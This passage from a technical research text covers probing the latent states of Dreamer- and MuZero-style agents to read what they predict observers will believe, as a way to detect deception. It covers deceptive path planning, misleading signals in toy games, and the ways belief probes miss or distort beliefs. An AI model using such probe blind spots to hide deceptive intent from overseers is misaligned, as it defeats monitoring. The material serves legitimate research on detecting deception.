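Moreno and colleagues' Tiger game, which has a tiger and two doors, shows why they draw several states instead of one. The first player gains 1 by opening the door with the prize, loses 5 by opening the one with the tiger, and neither gains nor loses by listening. The second player (the listener) hears whether the tiger growls but not from which side, and earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the first player will open a door or listen again.

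Let $q$ be the first player's probability that the tiger is on the left. For the listener, $q$ is 0.5 before any growl and equally likely to be 0 or 1 after one. Its average is therefore 0.5 in both cases. A single state drawn from the first player's belief is "left" with a probability equal to this average, so a model that learns from one such state at a time cannot distinguish the two cases.

If the model learns from $K$ states drawn from the same belief, the probability that all of them are "left" is the average of $q^K$:

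$$\text{growl: }\tfrac12\cdot 1^K+\tfrac12\cdot 0^K=\tfrac12,\qquad \text{silence: }\left(\tfrac12\right)^K.$$

With ten states, this is 0.5 after a growl and about 0.001 after silence. Two states would be enough in principle, since they give 0.5 and 0.25.

An ordinary probe would run into the same problem. Suppose an experimenter labels the listener's latent states with $q$ and fits a probe by minimizing squared error. The listener cannot know which door the growl came from, so the best probe outputs 0.5 every time. Its $R^2$ would be 0, the same as for a listener that had learned nothing about the first player. A probe with three categories ("sure of left", "sure of right" and "unsure") would do better, because its ideal output is 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after a growl, and 0, 0 and 1 after silence. When a belief covers many states, an experimenter could fit probes for $q$ and $q^2$, which together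 give the mean and spread of $q$.

Even the full distribution over beliefs can leave out what matters for deception. Suppose that the listener can set off a loudspeaker that always plays a growl behind the door without the tiger, and that the first player takes the recording for the real thing. The predicted error $\varepsilon$, which subtracts the probability that the agent gives to a proposition from the probability that it expects the observer to give, is the same whatever happens:

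| What the first player hears | First player's probability for left | Listener's average estimate of it | Predicted error $\varepsilon$ | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real growl | 1 or 0, always correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The recording | 1 or 0, always wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The real growl and the recording lead to the same distribution over beliefs, because each leaves the first player sure of left half the time and sure of right the other half. They differ only in how the belief relates to the tiger's position. When an agent is uncertain about the truth, the experimenter should therefore label each episode with the distance between the observer's belief and the truth, and fit a probe directly to that distance. Subtracting one average from another is safe only when the agent knows the true state, as the robot with the key does.

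### What training on several states achieved

Moreno and colleagues tested their method on the Tiger game by pairing a learning listener with a first player that plays optimally. The listener's policy received only states generated by its own belief model. Listeners solved the game when this model had learned from ten states at a time, but failed badly when it had learned from one at a time.

They repeated the test with a third player. The second player now starts either close enough to hear a growl or too far away, and may decline to guess. The third player hears nothing, but sees where the second player is and has to predict whether the second player will guess. This requires a belief about what the second player believes about the first player's belief. Again, only the agents that had learned from ten states succeeded. The failures were inevitable because a model trained on single states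 gives the policy no way to tell the cases apart. The successes are more informative because they show that a network can learn these distributions from experience.

Running with Scissors is a harder test. Two players move around a 15-by-23 grid and collect rocks, papers and scissors. Each sees only a small window around itself, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The final reward follows the rules of rock-paper-scissors, so a player does best by working out what its opponent is collecting and then collecting what beats it. The belief models predict the private counts of rocks, papers and scissors collected.

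The researchers trained each type of agent alongside three ordinary agents and three specialists, which earned extra reward for collecting a favourite item. In six runs per type, agents with first-order or second-order belief models both earned clearly more reward than an agent of the same design whose belief model did not shape its internal representation, and also more than an agent that learned to predict its opponent's actions and observations. When three second-order agents trained with three first-order agents, the second-order agents earned more on average over eight runs. In another eight runs with one state at a time instead of ten, this advantage disappeared, and the second-order agents seemed to do slightly worse.

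The last comparison is the best evidence that distributions over beliefs are useful outside a toy game, because both versions had a second-order model and differed only in the number of states. It does not show that the agents' estimates matched their opponents' beliefs, because each agent's training targets came from its own network, which may have produced different beliefs from its opponents' networks.

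### Choosing an observer model

An experimenter who wants labels for a probe also has to decide how the observer forms beliefs. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that real records of behaviour contain no labels for beliefs, and that without labels nobody can tell whether a model has inferred a mental state or only something correlated with it. They therefore simulate pedestrians and assign each one beliefs about which of 24 places are open. All 24 are open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. False beliefs are rare in the simulation, so Doering and colleagues had to give them extra weight in training.

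Assigned beliefs are the cleanest labels available because they produce the simulated behaviour. But these pedestrians keep the same beliefs throughout an episode, and labelling a predicted belief requires an observer whose beliefs change in response to the agent's actions.

A scripted Bayesian filter is one such observer. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, use one in which an observer watches an agent move across a grid and tries to infer its goal $G$. If the agent started at $s_0$ and is now at $s_T$, the observer's belief is approximately

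$$\hat P(G\mid s_T)\propto P(G)\,\exp\big(V_G(s_T)-V_G(s_0)\big).$$

$P(G)$ is the observer's initial probability for the goal. $V_G(s)$ is higher when the remaining route from $s$ to $G$ has a lower cost, so moving towards a goal makes it more probable. Suppose there are two goals, each step has a cost of 1, and the observer expects the agent to take nearly the shortest route. If the agent moves two steps closer to goal A and two steps further from goal B, an observer who began with equal probabilities gives 0.98 to A. An observer who began with 0.1 for A gives it 0.86. $V_G$ depends on a parameter for how inefficient the observer expects the agent to be, so changing that parameter also changes the label. Because the approximation uses only the current position, a long detour and a direct route to the same square get the same label.

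In their study of dialogue, Abdulhai and colleagues define a simpler, naive listener that takes every stated fact to be true with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a small chance of falsehood. This listener ignores the speaker's motives and learns nothing from what the speaker leaves out. It also treats the facts as independent, but Abdulhai and colleagues point out that a real house buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly conclude that it has many bedrooms.

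To compute their deception score, however, they asked a language model to guess the listener's beliefs, and such guesses can be poor labels. In one of their examples, a charity worker talks repeatedly about a plan to build a community kitchen. By the end, according to the recorded beliefs, the donor has stopped believing in the kitchen and started believing that the charity has high administrative costs, which the worker never mentioned. These two changes account for the conversation's entire score. The researchers attribute the score to the worker's silence about other weaknesses, but the donor had false beliefs about those from the start.

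Other observers learn from one episode to the next. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained a recurrent network, using only honest paths, to infer which of five goals an agent was heading for. The agent then tried to hide its goal over 400 episodes. In each episode, the observer saw the first 40 to 60% of the path, gave a probability to each goal, then learned the true goal and updated its network. The observer got better at inferring the goals of agents that kept to a fixed deceptive strategy, so the belief used to label a given path should be different in episode 400 than in episode 1. Over 100 runs, the most successful agent adjusted its policy after every episode and also tried to anticipate how the observer would change.

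That agent's policy received only its current coordinates, and the observer's belief depended on the route taken and on how much the observer had already learned, so the policy could not have tracked that belief during an episode. Whatever the agent had learned about the observer was in its weights, which changed after each episode, so a probe fitted to one version of the agent might not work on the next. Cao and colleagues also assume only that the observer's stated probabilities for the true goal rank paths in the same order as its underlying beliefs. If an experimenter can assume only this, it makes more sense to score a probe on whether it ranks situations correctly than on whether it recovers exact probabilities.

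A simple case shows how much the choice of observer matters. Suppose a robot points to one of two boxes to indicate where a key is, and points to the wrong one 70% of the time. The observer starts with no idea where the key is, and the robot points to the red box.

| Observer | Probability that the key is in the red box |
|---|---|
| Naive listener with $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 0.95 |
| Bayesian who knows how often the robot misleads | 0.30 |
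| Learner who starts out as trusting as the naive listener | 0.95 |
| The same learner after 20 episodes, 14 of them misleading | 0.63 |
| The same learner after 100 episodes, 70 of them misleading | 0.41 |

(The learner finds out after each episode whether the robot was honest, and begins as if it had already seen 19 honest episodes and one misleading one.)

Pointing to red makes the naive listener more confident in red and the informed Bayesian less confident. A robot that wants the person to believe "red" should therefore point to the red box if the person is a naive listener and to the blue box if the person is an informed Bayesian. An experimenter who assumes the wrong observer model could conclude that the robot was trying to inform the person when it was trying to mislead them.

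The observer that the agent met in training is usually the best starting point, because the aim is to recover what the agent expects. An agent that trained only with naive listeners will probably expect a sceptic to trust it too. If the experimenter doesn't know which observer model the agent has learned, they can fit a separate probe for each candidate and compare the probes on new episodes where the labels differ, though a good fit could still have other explanations. The experimenter can also label each state with a range of probabilities that covers all the plausible observers. A set of probability distributions used this way is called a credal set. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), researchers have not yet used credal sets to model theory of mind.

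## Reading predicted beliefs from Dreamer-style latent states

An experimenter with labels for the observer's belief can fit a probe to the latent states that a Dreamer agent forms as it watches. To read a predicted belief, they have to apply the probe to the latent states in a rollout, which Dreamer computes differently.

### The two parts of the latent state

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state $z_t=(h_t,u_t)$ has a deterministic part $h_t$, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and a stochastic part $u_t$, which the model draws at random. (Papers on Dreamer usually write $z_t$ for the stochastic part alone.) Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, define them as follows:

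$$\begin{aligned} h_t&=f(h_{t-1},u_{t-1},a_{t-1})\\ u_t&\sim q(u_t\mid h_t,o_t)\quad\text{(posterior)}\\ \hat u_t&\sim p(\hat u_t\mid h_t)\quad\text{(prior)} \end{aligned}$$

The deterministic part of the latent state depends only on the past. When the robot is acting in the real room, the stochastic part comes from the posterior, which also uses the current observation $o_t$. A rollout has no observations, so the model draws the stochastic part from the prior, which predicts it without $o_t$.

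The stochastic part consists of categorical variables, typically 32 with 32 options each, and each sample takes one option from every variable. Given $h_t$, the prior predicts each variable independently of the others.

Training minimizes three losses at every step. Let $D_t$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, which measures in nats how badly the prior predicted what the posterior contains. Then

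$$\mathcal L_t=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\max(1,D_t)+0.1\,\max(1,D_t).$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is low when the latent state lets the model reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The other two terms have the same form but train different parts of the model. The dynamics loss, with a weight of 1, moves the prior towards the posterior. The representation loss, with a weight of 0.1, moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent state easier to predict. Neither has any effect when $D_t$ is below 1 nat. Hafner and colleagues added this threshold because the model could otherwise make the latent state trivial to predict by storing nothing about its observations.

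### What would put a belief there

Suppose the person last saw the key in the red box in half of the training episodes, and in the blue box in the other half. When they come back, they turn towards the box where they believe the key is. If $h_t$ contains nothing about what the person saw, the prior gives each direction a probability of one half, and the turn adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, to $D_t$. If $h_t$ contains enough to work out the person's belief, the prior can predict the turn, which then adds nothing to $D_t$. Training on the dynamics loss can therefore lead $h_t$ to encode the belief, or something else that predicts the turn equally well.

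The model can learn to track the person's belief when the person reacts to it where the robot can see. If the person sits down regardless of what they believe, the belief doesn't affect later observations, so the model can't learn it from them. Reward can replace a visible reaction. If the robot earned a bonus whenever the person was wrong about the key, the model would have to predict the bonus, and tracking the person's belief would help even if the person never moved.

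A visible reaction may still not be enough, because of the 1-nat threshold. If the turn is the only unpredictable event at that step, $D_t$ is 0.69, and learning to predict the turn would not reduce the loss. With three boxes, the turn contributes $\ln 3$, about 1.10 nats, of which training could remove only the 0.10 above the threshold. The turn's full contribution counts toward the loss only if other events at that step already bring $D_t$ above 1 nat. If two of the model's categorical variables both record the turn, the prior has to predict each one separately, and together they contribute 1.39 nats. An experimenter who trains the agent could avoid the problem by adding boxes or lowering the threshold.

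The reaction also has to be conspicuous enough for the posterior to record it. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) suspected that the ball covers too few pixels to have much effect on a world model's training. When they gave those pixels extra weight in DreamerV3's reconstruction loss, the average score of policies trained inside the model rose from −19.2 to −13.4, on a scale from −21 to 21. A glance towards a box might cover even fewer pixels than the ball.

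Two newer variants don't reconstruct images. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), R2-Dreamer aligns its latent state with the encoder's summary of the current image, while NE-Dreamer predicts the summary of the next one. NE-Dreamer therefore gets additional training in predicting what a person will do, provided that the encoder's summary captures that behavior.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested how much information a training signal must provide before a model stores something. The study trained a Dreamer-style model on images that combined four slowly changing quantities with a large distracting pattern. The quantities could be recovered linearly from the images with an $R^2$ of about 0.85. When the model also had to predict a single number based on them, it stored very little about them, and a probe recovered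 them with an $R^2$ of 0.10. When the model had to predict all four, this rose to 0.765.

In a separate, exploratory experiment, Vakalis used a coefficient that a model could infer only by accumulating evidence over many steps. Accumulating this evidence accounted for about 0.3% of the prediction loss, and a model trained only to predict the next token did not store the coefficient. Adding a direct target for the coefficient fixed this. A model could easily fail to store an observer's belief for the same reason, because a loss of 0.69 nats that arises once in a 500-step episode averages only about 0.0014 nats per step.

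A long delay between what the person sees and how they react makes learning even harder. Dreamer learns from short stretches of recorded episodes, and DreamerV2 starts each stretch from a blank latent state. Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, trained DreamerV2 in mazes where the agent had to keep returning to coloured objects. In their second-smallest mazes, carrying the latent state over between stretches raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.4. Adding a loss for predicting where the objects were raised it to 44.5, about the same as a human player. Remembering the objects helped the agent earn reward, yet it did not remember them well enough without the added loss. An observer's belief usually matters less to the reward, so learning to track it would probably require such a loss even more.

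### Taking a reading

Dreamer's actor does not run rollouts when it chooses an action, so the experimenter has to run them. For the robot with the key, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the world model over everything the robot has observed and done up to the decision, and keep the resulting latent state $z_t$.
2. Choose a first action, such as moving the key.
3. Compute $h_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action, then draw $\hat u_{t+1}$ from the prior. Repeat with further actions until the person has come back.
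4. Apply two probes to the imagined latent state, one for the person's belief and one for the key's real position.
5. Start again from the same $z_t$ with new random draws, and keep the readings from every rollout.
6. Do the same for the alternative action, such as leaving the key alone, and compare the two sets of readings.

If $\psi$ is the belief probe and $\hat z^{(n)}_{t+k}$ is the imagined latent state in rollout $n$, the average predicted belief is

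$$\hat b_{t+k}(\phi\mid z_t,a)\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi\big(\hat z^{(n)}_{t+k}\big).$$

The first step needs the whole history, because earlier events can affect the current latent state only through $h_t$. *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, a student project by Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa, may show what happens without that history. They probed DreamerV3 for the player's coordinates in Crafter, a survival game. A linear probe reached an $R^2$ of about 0.22 from the stochastic part of the latent state and roughly zero from the deterministic part, $h_t$. They describe passing randomly sampled images through the model. If they left out the preceding frames, $h_t$ would have had the same starting value for every image, and no probe could have recovered anything from it.

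After the first action, the experimenter can let the agent's policy choose the rest or impose a fixed sequence. If the policy chooses, the comparison covers everything the robot would do next, including putting the key back before the person returns. A fixed sequence isolates the effect of the first action, but its later actions may no longer fit the imagined states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that replaying recorded actions in random rollouts tended to produce such mismatches.

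The person may come back after 10 steps in one rollout and 14 in another, so it helps to have another probe for whether they are in the room. If they are away for long, the rollouts have to be longer than any the agent trained on. Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer's policy on 16-step rollouts, and a separate network, the critic, estimates later reward. If the person returned 40 steps after the robot moved the key, a training rollout that began at the decision to move it would have ended before they returned. The probe would still show what the world model predicts the person will believe, but the policy might have learned to move the key without using any such prediction.

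### One sample is one possible world

Each draw from the prior picks one option for every categorical variable, and later states depend on those picks, so each rollout is one way events might go. Suppose the robot would see the person's face if the person looked back through the window. In some rollouts the face appears, and the person knows that the key is in the blue box. In the others, the person still believes it is in the red one. The robot's belief about the person corresponds to how often each kind of rollout occurs, not to either kind on its own.

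In the earlier case, the person looks back in one episode out of five, but the robot can never see it happen. The random draws represent only what the robot might observe, so until the person comes back, the rollouts will not divide into those with a look and those without. A probe fitted by minimizing squared error should therefore give a probability of about 0.8 for red in every rollout.

The rollouts divide when the imagined person walks to a box, which should be the red one in about 400 of the 500 rollouts and the blue one in about 100. A probe for what the person believed on coming back should then read nearly 1 in the first group and nearly 0 in the second. The readings average 0.8 both before and after the walk, but only the later ones show that the robot expects the person to be sure one way or the other. To recover the distribution over beliefs, the experimenter has to continue the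 rollouts past the person's reaction or fit a probe with separate categories, as for the Tiger game.

A few rollouts could miss the less likely case, in which the person looked back. With five rollouts, the chance of missing it is $0.8^5$, or about one in three. With 500, the standard error of the average belief is about 0.02.

If the robot instead does not move the key, the person should be correctly sure of red in all 500 rollouts. Moving the key therefore lowers the average probability the person gives red from 1 to 0.8 and raises the predicted error from 0 to 0.8. The belief probe alone would show only that the person becomes a little less sure of red, so the experimenter also needs the probe for the key's real position to see that the person is now usually wrong.

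Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also started 500 DreamerV3 rollouts from a single posterior state and averaged the latent vectors at each step before comparing them with what really happened. That is reasonable for measuring overall accuracy, but to measure beliefs, the experimenter should apply the probe to each rollout before any averaging. Averaging a latent state in which the person is sure of red with one in which they are sure of blue could give a vector that looks like uncertainty, or one unlike anything the model normally produces.

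Some of the variation between rollouts will come from the model's mistakes. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) shows five DreamerV2 rollouts that continue from the same 15 frames with the same actions, and an object changes colour towards the end. If the two boxes swapped colours in some rollouts, the belief readings would vary even if the robot had no uncertainty about the person.

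### Fitting a probe for imagined states

An experimenter would normally fit the probe to posterior states, because recorded episodes supply the labels. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider warn that imagined states can drift outside the range of states used for fitting. A wrong reading from a long rollout could then come from an error in the probe rather than in the model.

A posterior state also contains information from the current observation, which the prior may be unable to predict. In one experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave DreamerV3's encoder the true velocities of a cart and pole along with the image. This did not improve its rollouts, and they suggest that one reason may be that only the posterior had access to the velocities. A belief probe could have a similar problem if it learned to recognise the person's belief from the way they walked. It would do well on recorded episodes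 but fail on rollouts that represented the walk only vaguely.

Fitting the probe directly to imagined states is a poor remedy if the labels come from recorded episodes. The experimenter could encode the first half of an episode, generate the second half with the recorded actions, and label the imagined states with the belief the person really had. But the person might look through the window in the rollout and not in the recording. Since the recorded outcome has no connection with the model's random draws, the probe would learn to ignore what happened in a particular rollout. At best, it could recover the average prediction, and it might do some of the forecasting itself.

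A better solution is to use DreamerV3's image decoder to turn the imagined states into pictures, work out what the imagined person has seen, and label each state with the belief that follows from it. This works only if the pictures are clear enough and the variant has a decoder. A simpler check is to apply the ordinary posterior probe one step beyond an encoded state, where the prediction and the recording should nearly agree, and then measure how quickly the probe's accuracy falls over further steps.

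Probes on imagined states can work when the states are a short time ahead. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) describes a navigation model, not a version of Dreamer, that predicts a latent state 0.4 seconds ahead. Decoders recovered depth, free space and the layout of objects from that state. The decoded map of occupied space had a 34.8% overlap with the true map. The same kind of decoder reached at most 29.8% using features that standard image encoders computed from the real future frame. The model was not trained to represent occupied space.

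### What researchers have decoded

The results so far all concern physical facts, such as where objects are and how fast they move, and not an observer's belief.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models that had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. One of them, IRIS, turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer. The other, DIAMOND, generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Neither has Dreamer's two-part latent state. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and fitted linear probes at every layer. The best results for Breakout, with the controls, were these $R^2$ values:

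| Condition | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

A negative value means that the probe did worse than always guessing the average. A linear probe could already find the paddle in the raw pixels, so the high paddle scores are no evidence that the models learned anything. The ball is a better test, because the probes failed on pixels and on the random model but succeeded on both trained models. However, most of that success came from perception. In IRIS, the component that turns images into tokens already gave an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that does the predicting added only 0.02.

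Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses these directions by adding $\alpha$ times the probe's direction to the hidden state and measuring how much the predicted tokens changed, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence had a correlation of 0.97 with $\alpha$, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses the direction. But Zhang reports no tests with random directions, and those could well have given the same correlation. For small $\alpha$, the divergence grows roughly as $\alpha^2$ in any direction that affects the output, and $\alpha^2$ itself has a correlation of about 0.97 with $\alpha$ if the values of $\alpha$ are evenly spaced from zero.

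The size of the effect is a little more informative. At the largest push, the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball directions did (0.033 against 0.002). But the test didn't include random directions, so we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than any push of that length would produce. It also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. An equivalent test for a belief probe would push the latent state towards "the person believes blue" and check whether the imagined person walks to the blue box more often than after a random push of the same length.

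Zhang decoded only what was visible on the screen. Evidence about memory is more relevant to decoding a person's belief, which is not visible and depends on events that may be long past. Pasukonis and colleagues set up a standard test in which a probe must recover a maze's walls, or objects that may be out of view, from a frozen model's latent state. A linear probe was too weak, so they used a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Because a probe this powerful might extract anything from a record of past observations, they ran a separate check, which they say rules this out.

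*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda, 2025) found that DreamerV3's memory representations are sparse. Small subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the model's parameters kept full task performance, and editing the model through them changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone because it connects the memory to what the agent does. However, these edits changed the agent itself, whereas testing a belief probe would require changing one latent state without changing the agent. If DreamerV3 stored an observer's belief equally sparsely, a probe that favours a few units might find it with less data.

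### When rollouts drift towards the familiar

Even a perfect probe would depend on the quality of the rollouts. Berger and colleagues trained recurrent state-space models on four simulated movement tasks, such as making a cheetah run, with five training runs per task. They ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar latent states, and executed the same actions in the simulator to see where the body would have gone. To estimate uncertainty, they trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much their predictions differed.

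The error in the predicted body positions grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but the disagreement among the five networks did not. It stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, and in rollouts from unfamiliar states it started high but quickly fell to the same level. Plots of the latent states suggest that the rollouts drifted towards regions familiar from training, where the networks' predictions were similar. Berger and colleagues treat the plots as observations rather than definitive findings. The models also systematically overestimated the reward, probably because the familiar regions were those where the agent did well.

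The same drift could remove a false belief from the rollout. If the person watched the key move in most training episodes, a rollout in which they were out of the room might drift towards the usual case. The probe would then indicate that the person knows where the key is, and low disagreement between networks would make the reading look reliable.

This can happen even when the agent performs well. Lu and colleagues froze DreamerV3's world model after it had learned Pong and trained a new policy entirely inside it. In the real game, the original policy averaged −5.5 and the new one −20.9, close to the worst possible score. Across 26 Atari games, policies trained in DreamerV3's frozen models did worse than the originals in 23, although each original agent was trained only once per game. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to normal training, where the model only has to be accurate near the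 agent's current behaviour and keeps adjusting to new experience. Their tests with world models frozen partway through training only partly supported this explanation.

An experimenter can check for drift using episodes with known outcomes. They would take recordings in which the robot moved the key unseen, encode each one up to the move, and generate rollouts from there. If the person went to the wrong box in 80% of the recordings but only 30% of the rollouts, the model would be underestimating how often the person ends up deceived. The probe's reading could still accurately measure what the agent's model predicts, since the error could be in the prediction rather than in the probe. Decoding the imagined states into pictures would help to tell which.

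## Reading predicted beliefs from MuZero-style latent states

Unlike Dreamer, MuZero does not learn to predict observations. It can therefore learn to represent an observer's belief only through the agent's rewards and choices, which limits what a probe can recover from its latent states.

### Three functions and a search tree

MuZero's world model consists of three functions:

$$\begin{aligned} z_t^0&=e(o_1,\dots,o_t)&&\text{(representation)}\\ (\hat r_t^k,z_t^k)&=g(z_t^{k-1},a_{t+k-1})&&\text{(dynamics)}\\ (\hat\pi_t^k,\hat v_t^k)&=f(z_t^k)&&\text{(prediction)} \end{aligned}$$

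The representation function is MuZero's encoder. The dynamics function returns a reward and the next latent state, and the prediction function returns a policy and a value. The superscript $k$ is the number of steps taken inside the model, so $z_t^3$ is three steps into a rollout. The original MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so the same actions from the same latent state always produce the same rollout.

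Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes only its starting point, and applies the dynamics function to the next $K$ recorded actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^v(y_{t+k},\hat v_t^k)+\ell^\pi(\pi_{t+k},\hat\pi_t^k)\Big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^r(r_{t+k},\hat r_t^k).$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent received and $\pi$ is the policy its search recommended. The value target $y$ is the final result in board games. In Atari games, it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. No term compares $z_t^k$ with the latent state that the representation function later computes for the same moment.

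The representation function also receives only the last 32 frames and actions in Atari games, and the last eight board positions in Go. If the person left the room 40 frames ago, MuZero's input contains no record of what they saw before leaving. An experimenter would have to include more frames in the input or make the person's absence shorter.

To choose an action, MuZero builds a tree of latent states with $z_t^0$ at its root. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score,

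$$Q(z,a)+c\,\hat\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ is about 1.25. When the simulation reaches an action that it has not tried from that node, the dynamics function adds a latent state to the tree, the prediction function evaluates it, and the search updates the averages on the way back to the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The agent then favours the action that the search visited most.

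### Beliefs that lead to the same reward

A model can support good planning without describing the world accurately. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies $\mu$ and a set of functions $v$, if they always give the same Bellman update:

$$\mathcal T_\mu v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

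This is the expected one-step reward under $\mu$ plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by $\gamma$. Adding policies and functions rules out more models until only a perfect one remains.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies a weaker requirement that is closer to MuZero's training. The model only has to give the correct value for each policy in the set. Even when the set contains every policy, many models can meet this requirement, and planning with any of them yields an optimal policy for the real environment. If some feature of the state never affects value, the model can give it arbitrary dynamics. In one example, a model of a small grid world allowed diagonal moves that were impossible in the real grid, yet gave every policy the correct value.

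A MuZero-style latent state may omit an observer's belief when that belief doesn't affect expected rewards. Suppose two situations differ only in whether the observer's belief is $b$ or $b'$, and every policy would earn the same expected rewards from both. The value and reward targets are then the same on average, and the search has no basis for recommending different actions. The network can therefore give both situations the same latent state without increasing its training loss, and no probe could distinguish the two beliefs from that state.

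The war game shows how this could happen. The target attacks only if it gives "strong" a probability below 0.5, and a weak signaller that has defended gets 2 if the target holds back and 0 if it attacks. Suppose the signaller meets four kinds of target equally often, can see which kind it faces, and knows what each believes after a defence. If the latent state stores only what the reward requires, the best probe gives these readings:

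| Target's belief in "strong" | Target's response | Weak signaller's reward | Best probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Attacks | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Attacks | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Holds back | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | Holds back | 2 | 0.75 |

The probe has recovered only the side of the threshold, despite a fairly good overall $R^2$ of about 0.74. Among targets that hold back, its $R^2$ is 0. An experimenter should therefore score the probe separately on each side.

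What the latent state stores also depends on when the target responds. In the original game, the target responds within the same step, and MuZero's dynamics function returns the reward for that step along with the new latent state. No later reward has to be predicted from the new state, so it need not contain even which side of the threshold the predicted belief is on. The experimenter should let the target respond one step later, so that storing this information helps the model predict the reward.

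Merging target beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9 in the latent state does little harm to a judgement of intent. Under Ward and colleagues' subjective definition, the signaller could not intend to raise the target's belief from 0.6 to 0.9, because doing so brings no extra reward. The bigger problem is that the side of the threshold the belief falls on, the target's decision and the signaller's reward always change together, so a probe cannot show which of the three the latent state represents.

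Changing the game can separate them. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, and the signaller learns which only after acting. A weak signaller that defends then has an expected reward of 1 if the target's belief is 0.6 and 2 if it is 0.9, so the model has to distinguish these beliefs. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected reward would be $2b$, which identifies the belief exactly. But an experimenter could then recover the belief by halving the predicted value, without probing the latent state. A probe that receives only MuZero's predicted rewards, values and policies is therefore a useful comparison.

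A longer game can also separate the beliefs. Suppose the target later sees something that is four times as likely to come from a weak signaller. A belief of 0.9 falls to 0.69 and the target still holds back, whereas a belief of 0.6 falls to 0.27 and it attacks. If the target could see such evidence later, the two beliefs lead to different expected returns from the start.

Value equivalence allows MuZero to merge beliefs but does not require it. A trained network might represent 0.6 and 0.9 differently just because they arose from different-looking observations. A probe could detect this difference, but that would not show that planning uses it. Kim argues that the same probe cannot evaluate both a latent state meant for forecasting and one meant for deciding. For MuZero, this is a good reason to test first whether the latent state encodes which side of the threshold a belief falls on, and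 to treat recovery of the exact probability as an additional finding.

A MuZero-style learner is more likely to capture the hidden state when all of it affects the reward. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified learner of this kind in systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where a formula called the Kalman filter gives the best estimate of the hidden state. The paper proves that, with enough data, the learner comes close to recovering this estimate just by predicting costs, up to a rotation or reflection of the coordinates. The proof assumes that every part of the hidden state eventually affects the cost. This assumption fails in the war game, because the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 does not affect the cost.

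### Encoded and predicted states can use different codes

A probe fitted to encoded states may also fail on states from a rollout. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on two control tasks, including MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The latent states had only four or eight numbers, so the researchers could project them into three dimensions without losing much.

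The encoded states largely preserved the car's position and velocity, although MuZero was never trained to reconstruct either. However, the encoding distorted the distances between situations, placing those with similar values close together and those that looked alike but had very different values far apart.

The researchers then computed the latent states of a successful run in two ways. In one, they encoded every real observation. In the other, they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to predict the later states. The two paths should describe the same events, but across experiments they repeatedly separated, often into quite different regions of latent space.

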